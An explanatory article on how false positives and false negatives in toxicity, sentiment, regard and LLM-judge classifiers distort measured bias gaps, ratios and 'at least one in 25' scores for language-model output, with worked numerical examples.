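# How classifier errors affect bias scores computed over many generated texts

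## How a classifier turns generated texts into a bias score

A large language model learns to write from text that people wrote, and its output can treat some groups of people worse than others. Researchers usually look for such differences by having the model write thousands of texts about each group and counting how many have some harmful property, such as an insult or a demeaning picture of the person described. There are too many texts to read by hand, so a second program, the classifier, labels them, and a bias score compares the groups' counts. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence of prompting, generating and scoring as the standard way to judge a model by its text.

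The labelling program makes mistakes, and every mistake enters the counts. A reported difference between groups may therefore come from the labelling program's mistakes as well as from the language model.

### From prompts to a gap

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of this measurement in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, and later work still follows it. They wrote ten sentence openings with a blank for the person, five about occupation ("XYZ worked as") and five about respect ("XYZ was known for"). They filled each blank with six groups in turn (Black people, White people, women, men, gay people and straight people), which made 60 prompts. Two prompts built from the same opening differ only in the group named, so any systematic difference between their completions comes from that word or phrase.

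A language model picks its words partly at random, so one completion per prompt is weak evidence of bias. Sheng and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete the prompts many times and scored 500 texts per group in each of the two contexts. A classifier labelled every text negative, neutral or positive towards the person described. A group's *measured rate* is the share of its texts that the classifier flags, here as negative. GPT-2's occupation texts had higher negative rates for Black people than for White people, for women than for men, and for gay people than for straight people. In the respect texts, men fared worse than women.

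The last step compares two groups' rates, either by subtracting one from the other to get a *gap* or by dividing one by the other to get a ratio. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) prompted Gemma-3-1B-PT, a small Google model, with HolisticBias, a set of sentence templates that name demographic groups. Their toxicity classifier flagged 5.30% of the texts about Black people and 3.20% of the texts about White people. White minus Black gives a measured gap of −2.10 percentage points, and the ratio of Black to White is about 1.7. On a different set of prompts, the same model's rates were 0.49% for Black people and 0.00% for White people. The gap can still be computed for these rates, but the ratio of Black to White is undefined because its denominator is zero.

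The other set of prompts, *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021), uses 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia, covering 43 groups, instead of templates. The gender prompts name real film actors and actresses, keeping to one profession so that differences in occupation aren't mistaken for differences in gender. Wikipedia openings resemble ordinary prose more than templates do, but a prompt about one actor and a prompt about one actress differ in much more than gender. A gap between their scores can therefore partly reflect what Wikipedia happens to contain about each of them.

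Before scoring, Dhamala and colleagues replaced each person's name with "Person" so that the name itself would not affect the label. Other words can also affect it. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, completed 266 prompts 50 times each, for 13,300 texts per model, and warned that many classifiers score the word "poor" on its own as negative and the word "gay" as toxic. A completion that only repeats such a keyword from the prompt therefore changes the score.

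### What the instruments detect

A *bias classifier* is any automatic tool that labels whether a generated text has a harmful property. The properties vary widely between tools.

Toxicity models score text for abusive or disrespectful language. Detoxify, which Tenorio and colleagues used, is a neural network trained on toxic comments. It returns separate scores for categories such as insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. Perspective, from Google Jigsaw, returns a probability that a text is toxic. Much of the literature relies on it, but the service runs only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

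Sentiment tools measure whether the overall tone of a text is positive or negative. The usual one is VADER, which combines a list of words with emotional weights and some rules for context. Because VADER doesn't account for whom a text is about, Sheng and colleagues introduced *regard*, which measures how a text makes the person in it look. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. A sentence reporting the death of XYZ, who was known for his kindness, has negative sentiment but positive regard. Sentiment and regard differ most in texts about jobs, where VADER's output correlated with human regard labels at 0.54, compared with 0.69 in texts about respect. Sheng and colleagues then trained a regard classifier on 212 human-labelled texts, and Tenorio and colleagues were still using it in 2026.

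LLM judges now do much of the labelling. A judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions that define the property to label. For example, *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8 to sort replies about two equally qualified candidates by which candidate the outcome favours, with instructions to ignore tone and disclaimers. A reply could therefore insult one candidate and still count as equal treatment, while a toxicity model would label the same reply toxic.

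Small changes to a classifier's instructions can drastically change its error rates. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues regenerated replies to real ChatGPT prompts under different user names. GPT-4o then judged whether giving the two replies in a pair to different groups would amount to a harmful stereotype. When the instructions revealed which reply had gone to which group, GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference as harmful, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. Each label applies to a pair of replies, and the score is the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of pairs that reverse the stereotype. OpenAI still lists a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation" in the contents of its GPT-5.6 system card.

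Many tools return a number, and the researcher picks the cut-off that turns it into a label. Tenorio and colleagues count a text as negative when VADER scores it at −0.5 or lower, while Wald and Pfahler use a cut-off of −0.05. A text scored at −0.2 is neutral under the first rule and negative under the second, so changing the cut-off in effect creates a different classifier with different errors.

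### Classifier label against reference label

A classifier makes an error when its label for a text differs from the *reference label*, which is the label counted as correct. Reference labels usually come from human raters. A *labelled sample* is a set of texts that have both a classifier label and a reference label.

Human labels can be wrong too. Three people labelled each of Sheng and colleagues' texts, and their agreement on regard was 0.67 for the three main categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that groups of raters disagree systematically, so a judge can match the average rater and still differ from every group. Everything below nevertheless treats the reference label as correct. A second classifier is a poor replacement for that label, because two classifiers can agree by making the same mistake. *The Refusal–Compliance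 Tradeoff* (2026) reports agreement of 0.785 on a similar scale between two LLM judges that labelled refusals over 1.86 million items, but some of that agreement could come from shared mistakes.

Dhamala and colleagues checked their toxicity classifier against crowd workers. They published percentages, and the following counts reproduce those percentages to within rounding.

| | Raters: toxic | Raters: not toxic | Total |
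|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: toxic** | 39 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 48 |
| **Classifier: not toxic** | 19 (false negatives) | 73 (true negatives) | 92 |
| **Total** | 58 | 82 | 140 |

All the basic quantities come from this two-by-two table.

| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of texts with the property that the classifier flags | 39/58 = 67.2% |
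| False negative rate | share of texts with the property that the classifier misses; 1 − sensitivity | 19/58 = 32.8% |
| Specificity | share of texts without the property that the classifier leaves unflagged | 73/82 = 89.0% |
| False positive rate | share of texts without the property that the classifier flags; 1 − specificity | 9/82 = 11.0% |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.56 |
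| True rate | share of texts with the property, by reference label | 58/140 = 41.4% |
| Measured rate | share of texts that the classifier flags | 48/140 = 34.3% |
| Signed error | measured rate − true rate | −7.1 points |
| Accuracy | share of texts on which both labels agree | 112/140 = 80.0% |

Youden's J also equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It is the difference between the classifier's chance of flagging a text that has the property and its chance of flagging one that doesn't. A perfect classifier has a J of 1, and one that flags texts at random has a J of 0, whatever its accuracy.

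These error rates apply to the 140 texts and can't be assumed to hold for BOLD as a whole. The classifier flagged 34% of this sample but under 0.5% of all the texts in the study. If its false positive rate had been 11% across the study, it would have flagged about 11% of the texts even if none had been toxic. The sample evidently contained a far larger share of toxic and borderline texts than the study as a whole.

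Comparing groups requires a separate two-by-two table for each one. The *true gap* is the difference between the groups' true rates, and the *measured gap* is the difference between their measured rates. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for all groups, the classifier has *equal errors*, which epidemiologists call non-differential misclassification. If either differs between groups, it has *group-dependent errors*, or differential misclassification. The ratings from Eloundou and colleagues' judge correlated with the average human rating at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.75 for Asian–White comparisons, 0.67 for Black–White and 0.34 for Hispanic–White. A correlation is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity, so these figures do not establish group-dependent errors, but they give some reason to suspect them.

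### Sampling error and classifier error

Two quite different things separate a measured gap from a true one. The first is luck. Another run of the same model on the same prompts would produce other texts and slightly different rates. For groups A and B with measured rates $m_A$ and $m_B$ over $n_A$ and $n_B$ independent texts, the typical size of this random error in the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m_A(1-m_A)}{n_A} + \frac{m_B(1-m_B)}{n_B}}.$$

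With rates near 5% and 500 texts per group, the standard error of the gap between groups is 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than a one-point gap. With 50,000 texts per group, it falls to 0.14 points. Generating more texts takes little effort, so sampling error is easy to reduce.

Classifier error, by contrast, does not shrink as the number of texts grows. Suppose the toxicity classifier above labelled ten times as many texts of the same kind. It would flag about 390 toxic texts, miss 190 and wrongly flag 90, and the measured rate would still be about 34% against a true rate of 41%. The larger sample would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. The errors would cancel if false positives and false negatives were equally numerous, but nothing ensures that they are. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos and similar noise to 3,822 model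 responses and compared four LLM judges' verdicts before and after. At realistic noise levels, changes from neutral to biased outnumbered changes from biased to neutral by up to 120 to 1. The study measures how stable each judge is rather than how often it is right, but mistakes that lopsided push a rate in one direction however many texts are scored.

Significance tests account only for sampling error. Dhamala and colleagues found that VADER flagged 6.9% of the texts from male prompts as negative and 4.7% of those from female prompts, with p < 0.01. In their check against human raters, VADER flagged only 53% of the texts that the raters called negative, and the raters called only 46% of VADER's flagged texts negative. The test is good evidence that VADER's labels differ between the two sets of texts, but the texts themselves may not differ in the same way, because VADER's error rates could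 vary by gender. The published error figures pool the two genders, so they can't settle this. The problem grows with sample size. Eloundou and colleagues analysed about 1.1 million prompts and noted that with so many, differences of less than 1% can be statistically significant, including differences that human raters might not notice.

### Why one accuracy figure says little about a gap

Papers often vouch for a classifier with its overall accuracy. Accuracy is the wrong summary for this purpose, for a reason visible in the arithmetic. Write FP and FN for the numbers of false positives and false negatives among a group's $n$ texts. Then

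$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{FP + FN}{n}, \qquad \text{signed error} = \frac{FP - FN}{n}.$$

False positives raise the measured rate and false negatives lower it, so the error in the rate depends on the difference between their numbers, whereas accuracy depends on their total. The measured gap between groups A and B equals the true gap plus the error in A's rate minus the error in B's, where each error is the measured rate minus the true rate.

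Two hypothetical groups have 1,000 texts each, and 100 texts in each group are harmful, so the true gap is zero. In group A, the classifier misses 20 harmful texts and wrongly flags 80 harmless ones, so it flags 160 in total. In group B, it misses 80 and wrongly flags 20, so it flags 40. Its accuracy is 90% in both groups, so even reporting accuracy by group would not reveal the problem. The measured rates are 16% for group A and 4% for group B, and the 12-point gap comes entirely from classifier errors.

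Accuracy is even less informative when the property is rare. If 4% of texts are toxic, a program that never flags anything is 96% accurate, but its J is 0 and it will report a gap of zero between any two groups.

A classifier's reported accuracy can rest on little evidence. Sheng and colleagues report about 79% accuracy for the regard classifier, averaged over five training runs, on a test set of 30 texts. They give separate figures for each context (78% for respect, 79% for occupation) but not for each group. Only nine of the test texts were negative, so any estimate of the classifier's sensitivity to negative regard rests on those nine, even though the study compares six groups.

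## How false positives and false negatives move the gap between two groups

When sampling error is small, the true rate in each group and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for that group determine the measured gap between the groups. The same five-point loss of specificity can widen the gap or erase it, depending on which group's texts it affects.

### From error rates to the gap identity

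A group's flagged texts are its true positives plus its false positives. If its true rate is $p$, its measured rate $m$ is

$$m = \text{Se}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p),$$

where Se is the sensitivity and FPR the false positive rate.

Suppose 10% of the texts about group A and 4% of the texts about group B are harmful, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for both groups. Among 1,000 texts about A, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so A's measured rate is 12.5%. Among 1,000 texts about B, it correctly flags 32 of the 40 harmful ones and wrongly flags 48 of the 960 harmless ones, so B's measured rate is 8.0%. The measured gap is therefore 4.5 percentage points, while the true gap is 6.

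Subtracting $p$ from the measured rate gives the group's signed error, $b$:

$$b = \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p) - \text{FNR}\cdot p,$$

with FNR for the false negative rate. Group A has 45 false positives and 20 misses per 1,000 texts, so its signed error is +2.5 points. Group B has 48 false positives and 8 misses, so its signed error is +4.0 points. Taking the difference between the groups gives the gap identity:

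$$(m_A - m_B) - (p_A - p_B) = b_A - b_B.$$

The right-hand side is 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5 points, which matches the drop in the measured gap. The identity holds regardless of how the classifier works or why it errs. Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977) analysed the same bias for misdiagnosed patients, and Crayton (2026) applies the analysis to automatic scoring of LLM output in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*.

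The signed errors differ even though the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, because the same error rates apply to different numbers of harmful and harmless texts. Group B has more harmless texts for the classifier to flag wrongly and fewer harmful ones for it to miss. Equal error rates produce equal signed errors only when the groups' true rates of harmful text are also equal or the classifier is perfect.

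Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the measured rate equals the true rate when the true rate is FPR / (FPR + FNR). The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when it is above. For the classifier in the example, the point is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%, and errors move every measured rate a quarter of the way from the true rate towards it. Group A's rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, and group B's rises from 4% to 7%. A group with a true rate of 50% would be measured at 42.5%.

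### Equal errors shrink the gap

If the errors pull both groups the same fraction of the way towards the same point, the groups end up closer together. To see by how much, rewrite the measured rate with Youden's J, which is Se − FPR:

$$m = \text{FPR} + J\cdot p.$$

When both groups share the same FPR and the same J, the FPR drops out of the difference:

$$m_A - m_B = J\,(p_A - p_B).$$

In the example, J is 0.75, so a true gap of 6 points is measured as 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points. As long as J is above zero, the measured gap has the same sign as the true gap, and a true gap of zero is measured as zero. J falls below zero only if the classifier flags a larger share of harmless texts than of harmful ones.

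Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, found this formula, which they credit to Rubin and co-workers, partly reassuring. When both groups have the same error rates, the measured difference can never exceed the true one, so an investigator who finds a significant difference can trust that one exists. But the errors reduce statistical power. In the running example, they shrink the gap and raise the measured rates to a range where random variation is larger, so a researcher needs about 2.5 times as many texts to distinguish the gap from sampling error equally clearly.

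That reassurance holds only if the error rates are the same in both groups and every case is in the right group. Bias studies mostly meet the second condition because the prompt names the group, but a model that continues a sentence about a woman may go on to describe her husband, and his description then counts as hers. Gullen and colleagues extended the formula to cover cases placed in the wrong group. If the groups are the same size and every error rate is 10%, the measured gap is 0.64 times the true gap, compared with 0.80 times when only the labels are wrong.

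The first condition, that error rates are the same in both groups, matters most here. Epidemiologists still teach the result with this condition attached. *Information bias*, a textbook chapter from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, says that equal errors in the outcome generally push a comparison towards zero, while errors that depend on the group can push it either way. It adds that even with equal errors, chance can push a single study's result away from zero. Researchers who use text classifiers often leave the condition out. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) describe the belief that misclassification only ever makes results conservative as a widespread misconception. They add that in a logistic regression, or in any regression with several predictors, even equal errors can exaggerate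 an effect. The shrinkage formula applies only to a simple difference between two rates.

### Group-dependent errors can do anything to the gap

Equal error rates also require more than a classifier that treats both groups alike. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of slurs and 50% of condescending remarks, whoever they are about. If slurs make up 80% of the harmful texts about group A and 40% of those about group B, its sensitivity is 0.86 for A and 0.68 for B. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of LLM judges that compare versions of AI agents, formally distinguishes equal treatment from equal overall error rates. A judge can treat the same kind of case identically for every version and still have different overall error rates, because the versions succeed and fail on different cases. A judge can also treat versions differently and have equal overall rates, if its version-specific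 mistakes happen to balance out. The gap depends only on the overall rates in each group, whatever produces them, but anyone trying to fix the classifier needs to know the cause.

The following cases keep the sensitivity at 0.80 throughout and change only the specificity or the true rates.

| Effect on the gap | Specificity, A / B | True rates, A / B | Measured rates, A / B | Signed errors, A / B (points) | True gap (points) | Measured gap (points) |
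|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | 0.95 / 0.95 | 10% / 4% | 12.5% / 8.0% | +2.5 / +4.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Grows | 0.90 / 0.95 | 10% / 4% | 17.0% / 8.0% | +7.0 / +4.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Vanishes | 0.95 / 0.90 | 10% / 4% | 12.5% / 12.8% | +2.5 / +8.8 | 6.0 | −0.3 |
| Reverses | 0.95 / 0.85 | 10% / 4% | 12.5% / 17.6% | +2.5 / +13.6 | 6.0 | −5.1 |
| Appears from nothing | 0.90 / 0.95 | 4% / 4% | 12.8% / 8.0% | +8.8 / +4.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

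A specificity of 0.90 is respectable for a toxicity model. Dhamala and colleagues' classifier had 0.89 when they checked it against crowd workers. But a five-point difference in specificity between the groups can still turn a 6-point gap into a 9-point gap or erase it. The gap in the last row comes entirely from classifier error, yet it would pass an ordinary significance test. It is about 2.5 standard errors from zero with 500 texts per group, and about 25 with 50,000.

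Li splits the measured gap in a way that explains all five rows. In the notation used here,

$$m_A - m_B = J_B\,(p_A - p_B) + (\text{Se}_A - \text{Se}_B)\,p_A + (\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B)(1-p_A).$$

The first term is the true gap multiplied by group B's J, which shrinks it. The other two terms come from differences between the classifier's error rates in the two groups, and they remain even when the true gap is zero. In the second row, they add 4.5 points (0.05 × 0.90) to a shrunken gap of 4.5. In the third row, where group B's J is 0.70, they subtract 4.5 points from a shrunken gap of 4.2, which leaves −0.3. The sign reverses only when the sum of these two terms has the opposite sign from the true gap and is larger in magnitude than the shrunken gap.

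Classifier errors can more easily overwhelm a small gap than a large one, which is a problem for bias measurement because researchers often report gaps of a few points or less. Developers face the same problem when they compare an AI agent with its next version, since the two tend to be close in quality. Li had three LLM judges assess 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using the results of running the code's tests as the reference labels. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, Li detected that errors contributed to the measured gap because they differed between the versions. Eight times, the judge's labels supported an upgrade that the test results could not establish. In a separate comparison of two customer-service agents on 155 tasks, one judge's labels reversed a nine-point gap because the judge penalised a procedural habit that had no bearing on whether the agent completed the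 task. That reversal occurred in real labels from the kind of judge that bias studies now use. However, the groups in these comparisons are software versions, so the figures don't measure how often judges err by demographic group.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also found a false effect in real data. They ran Perspective on 448,000 news-site comments that people had already labelled. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it was disproportionately likely to call a comment toxic by mistake when the comment disclosed racial or ethnic identity. The researchers then studied how toxicity relates to identity disclosure and to the likes a comment receives. They found a small negative effect of likes when they used Perspective's labels, but no detectable effect when they used the human labels. The correlation between identity disclosure and Perspective's mistakes was only 0.12, which many researchers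 would probably have dismissed as too weak to matter.

### When the errors cancel

A measured gap can also be exactly right despite a flawed classifier. By the identity, this happens when the two signed errors are equal:

$$\text{FPR}_A(1-p_A) - \text{FNR}_A\,p_A = \text{FPR}_B(1-p_B) - \text{FNR}_B\,p_B.$$

The measured gap equals the true gap only when false positives minus false negatives make up the same share of all texts in both groups. If an imperfect classifier has the same error rates for both groups, this happens only when the true rates are equal ($p_A = p_B$). If the error rates differ between groups, the errors can also cancel when the true rates differ, but only by chance.

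In the running example, the errors cancel out in the gap if the specificity for group A is 0.933 instead of 0.95. The classifier then wrongly flags 60 of A's 900 harmless texts and misses 20 of its 100 harmful ones, so it flags 40 more texts per 1,000 than are actually harmful. Group B has the same surplus, so the measured rates are 14% and 8%, and the measured gap of 6 points equals the true gap. Checking only the gap against human labels would not reveal these errors.

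Now suppose the developer retrains the language model and lowers A's true rate to 4%, the same as B's. The classifier's error rates stay the same, but A now has fewer harmful texts for it to miss and more harmless ones for it to flag. A's signed error therefore rises from 4.0 to 5.6 points, and its measured rate is 9.6%, compared with 8.0% for B. More than a quarter of the original gap still appears in the measured rates, although the true rates are now equal.

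The cancellation fails because each group's signed error depends on its true rate, falling by 1 − J points for every point added to that rate. For any given set of error rates, the pairs of true rates at which the errors cancel form a line, and there is no reason to expect a new model or set of prompts to produce a pair on it. An accurate measured gap for one model is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be accurate for the next. It is better to know the error rates in each group, though those can also change with the texts.

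### Why false positives dominate when the property is rare

Harmful text is often rare in these studies. In Tenorio and colleagues' study, a toxicity classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of the texts about Black people that Gemma wrote from BOLD's Wikipedia openings. At such rates, false positives can far outnumber misses because the classifier sees many harmless texts it could wrongly flag and very few harmful ones it could miss.

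If 500 of 100,000 texts are toxic (a true rate of 0.5%), a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 2% catches 400 of them and also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless texts. About 83% of its flags are false, and the measured rate is 2.39%, nearly five times the true rate. Better sensitivity barely helps, because about 80% of the flags would still be false even if the classifier caught all 500 toxic texts.

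*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If that share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. Missed violations can lower the estimate by at most the true share. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives and only requires that sensitivity stay acceptable. False positives are a severe problem for some current LLM tools. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms if 2% of entries are bad. This implies that GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag a bad entry as a good one.

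Rarity also affects how classifier errors move the gap. In Li's formula, a difference in sensitivity moves the gap in proportion to $p_A$, and a difference in false positive rates moves it in proportion to $1-p_A$. At a true rate of 10%, a one-point difference in false positive rates therefore moves the gap nine times as far as a one-point difference in sensitivity. At 0.5%, it moves the gap 199 times as far. The two have equal effects at a true rate of 50%. Above that, differences in sensitivity matter more, as they would in a study of something common, such as refusals of dangerous requests. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* likewise finds that in medical screening, false positive rates, and above all the difference between the two groups' rates, cause most of the bias.

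A difference in specificity could produce a gap as large as one measured in practice. On the HolisticBias prompts, Tenorio and colleagues measured toxicity rates of 5.30% for texts about Black people and 3.20% for texts about White people. Suppose that only 1% of the texts about each group were really toxic and that the classifier caught 80% of those. Specificities of 95.5% and 97.6% would then produce approximately the published rates, with no true gap. The assumed 1%, 80% and specificities are invented, and the gap may well be real. But the measured rates alone aren't enough to tell, and a two-point difference in specificity is easy to overlook.

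False positives can't outnumber flags, so a group with a measured rate of 0.49% has false positives in at most 0.49% of its texts. Low measured rates therefore limit how many percentage points false positives can add to a gap, although false positives may still account for the whole gap. Low measured rates don't set a similar limit on false negatives.

Dobi and colleagues offer a partial defence of false positives. Wrongly flagged items at Pinterest are rarely harmless and mostly borderline, so an inflated rate still reflects content that users would dislike. This is reasonable for a single rate followed over time, but less reassuring for a gap between groups, since a classifier may treat a text as borderline merely because it mentions one of the groups.

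### What human raters found

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) shows both the rare-property effect and its connection with groups. The DeepMind team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and made it less toxic by filtering its training data with Perspective, filtering its output with another classifier, steering its word choices, and combining these methods. Perspective's scores for the output fell dramatically. The team then had at least three people rate each of 300 texts from each version. Because high scores had become rare, the team included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this when computing averages.

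The raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic, but they disagreed with Perspective about the texts it still scored as very likely toxic (above 0.75). After strong detoxification, most of these were false positives, and their share grew as the team detoxified the model more heavily. This follows from the formula for the measured rate, because false positives make up a growing share of the flags as the true rate falls, even if the classifier gets no worse. Some samples were tiny, with only three texts left in the highest score band when the team combined all three methods, so the evidence comes from the trend across versions.

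The false positives were also spread unevenly. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's texts that scored above 0.5, compared with 30.2% for the model trained on the most heavily filtered data. Once most of the real toxicity was gone, text that mentioned gay people made up a large part of what Perspective still flagged. A bias score based on those flags could suggest that detoxification had left the model with a problem specific to gay people, when much of the problem came from Perspective's errors.

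Welbl and colleagues also compared two dialects by having the original model complete tweets, 25 times each. At least one completion had an automatic toxicity score above 0.5 for 72% of tweets in African-American English and 59% of tweets in White-aligned English, a 13-point gap. Human raters gave the completions average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10, respectively. The team concluded that toxicity was similar for both dialects and that the automatic scores could mislead.

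The conclusion may be right, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it looks. There is much better evidence that Perspective's high scores were often wrong than that the dialect gap was false. The raters saw only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, and with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, their scores are compatible with a gap of almost 10 points in the same direction. They also scored single texts, whereas the rates of 72% and 59% are based on the worst of 25 completions, which magnifies small differences. If every tweet were equally likely to draw a toxic completion, those rates would correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of single texts, and 100 ratings per dialect are far too few to confirm or rule out a gap of 1.5 points.

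*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) has the numbers that Welbl and colleagues lacked, though its texts were written by people rather than by a language model. It compares LLM labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites to test whether discussions become more toxic as replies pile up. Toxicity falls slightly, by 0.12 points per level of reply, according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points per level according to Claude Haiku 5.5's. The study compares shallow and deep comments instead of demographic groups, but the gap identity applies in the same way, and the gap has opposite signs under the two sets of labels.

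Yue and Vance traced the reversal to the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain it and 51% of those that used it four times or more. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10%. Commenters address each other more often in deep replies, so those replies collected more false positives, which accounted for 90% of the distortion. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments and changed nothing else, two thirds of the false rise disappeared. The word did not cause the same excess of false positives in conversations between people and chatbots, so it may matter little for generated text. But any other wording that triggers false positives would have the same effect if it were more common in texts about one group.

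A classifier that agrees better with human labels can still get the trend wrong. Yue and Vance also asked Haiku to rate comments from 0 to 100 and set the cut-off so that it flagged as many as the crowd did. They compared it with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, at the same flag rate. Haiku's agreement with the crowd, corrected for chance, was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for Gemma. Yet toxicity rose with depth according to Haiku's labels, while it fell according to both Gemma's and the crowd's. Yue and Vance proved that even a labeller with an agreement of 0.9, which few human raters reach on toxicity, could produce a trend anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

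## How the effect of errors depends on the score that is reported

Researchers compute several scores from a classifier's labels, and the same errors affect each one differently. A 5% false positive rate reduces the gap between two groups only slightly, but it can reduce their ratio by more than a third. If the score counts prompts with at least one flagged text, the same error rate can make a model that never writes anything toxic appear toxic on most prompts.

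### Ratios of rates

In the equal-error example (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95), true rates of 10% and 4% give a ratio of 2.5, but the measured rates of 12.5% and 8.0% give only 1.56. In general, when the groups share the same error rates,

$$\frac{m_A}{m_B} = \frac{\text{FPR} + J\,p_A}{\text{FPR} + J\,p_B}.$$

The false positive rate adds the same amount to the ratio's numerator and denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1. With no false positives, the ratio would be 2.5 even if the classifier caught only a tenth of the harmful texts, because the sensitivity cancels. Misses affect the difference between the rates more than false positives do. In the example, misses alone shrink it from 6 points to 4.8, and false positives take off only another 0.3. If a classifier treats both groups alike, the ratio is therefore the safer score when the classifier mostly misses harmful texts, and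 the difference is safer when it mostly flags harmless ones.

The measured ratio is less accurate when the texts being counted are rarer. With true rates of 1% and 0.4%, the true ratio is still 2.5, but the same classifier flags 5.75% and 5.30% of the texts, which gives a measured ratio of 1.08.

If the classifier's error rates are the same for A and B, a researcher can recover the true ratio from the false positive rate alone, since the ratio equals $(m_A - \text{FPR})/(m_B - \text{FPR})$. However, the researcher has to know that rate precisely. For Tenorio and colleagues' toxicity rates of 5.30% and 3.20%, the true ratio is 1.7 with no false positives, 2.75 if the false positive rate is 2%, and 11.5 if it is 3%.

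Errors that differ between groups can also move the ratio away from 1 when the true rates are equal. The specificities that produced a 4.8-point gap also produce a ratio of 1.6. A difference in sensitivity multiplies the ratio, even without false positives. Catching 80% of the harmful texts about A and 60% of those about B inflates the ratio of A's rate to B's by a third.

### At least one flagged text in 25

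*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a score that many later papers copied. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and the score is the share of prompts with at least one continuation rated 0.5 or higher for toxicity. All five models in the study scored near or above 50%, even on non-toxic prompts. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, also reports that a batch of 25 continuations of a mild prompt was very likely to include one that Perspective rated as toxic.

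Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the classifier wrongly flags 5% of its texts. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of a prompt's 25 continuations is flagged is $0.95^{25}$, or 28%, so the model scores 72%. A false positive rate of 2.7% would be enough for a score of 50%. The early models did write toxic text, so false positives alone do not explain their scores, but a low rate of flagged texts can produce a high score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), 4.2% of GPT-2's texts exceeded the 0.5 cut-off. If those flags were independent, about 66% of prompts would have at least one flagged text in 25.

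More sampling makes the distortion worse. *Aya Model* (2024) notes that the score rises with the number of continuations. The harmless model above would score 23% with 5 continuations, 72% with 25 and 99% with 100. Scores are also hard to compare across classifiers. *Whispering Experts* (2024) kept the 25 continuations but replaced Perspective with another classifier, because the model behind Perspective could change without notice. If such a change raised the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, a harmless model's score would rise from 22% to 40%.

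If the false positive rate is 1% for one group and 2% for the other, the scores differ by 17 points even when no text is toxic. At higher rates, both scores approach 100%, and the errors shrink real gaps instead. In the equal-error example, the true scores are 93% for group A and 64% for group B, but the measured scores are 96% and 88%, so the gap falls from 29 points to 9. The classifier's errors remove more than two thirds of this gap, compared with a quarter of the gap measured on single texts.

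All these figures assume that errors are independent, and they often aren't. *GLaM* mentions continuations that repeat phrases from the prompt. A classifier that reacts wrongly to such a phrase will make the same mistake many times in one batch. If $f_i$ is the false positive rate on continuations of prompt $i$, a harmless model's score is the average over prompts of

$$1 - (1 - f_i)^{25}.$$

For a given average false positive rate, the expected share of prompts with at least one false positive is highest when every prompt has the same rate. With 25 texts per prompt, an average rate of 5% gives a share of 72% if every prompt has that rate, 20% if a fifth of the prompts have a rate of 25% and the rest have none, and 5% if one prompt in twenty always triggers the error and the rest never do.

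The classifier can have equal error rates for both groups and still produce a large false gap between their scores. If it wrongly flags 5% of the texts about each group, but the errors are spread evenly across prompts for group A and confined to a fifth of the prompts for group B, the scores are 72% for A and 20% for B. An error rate estimated from scattered single texts can't show how the errors are distributed across prompts. A researcher would need reference labels for whole batches of texts generated from the same prompt.

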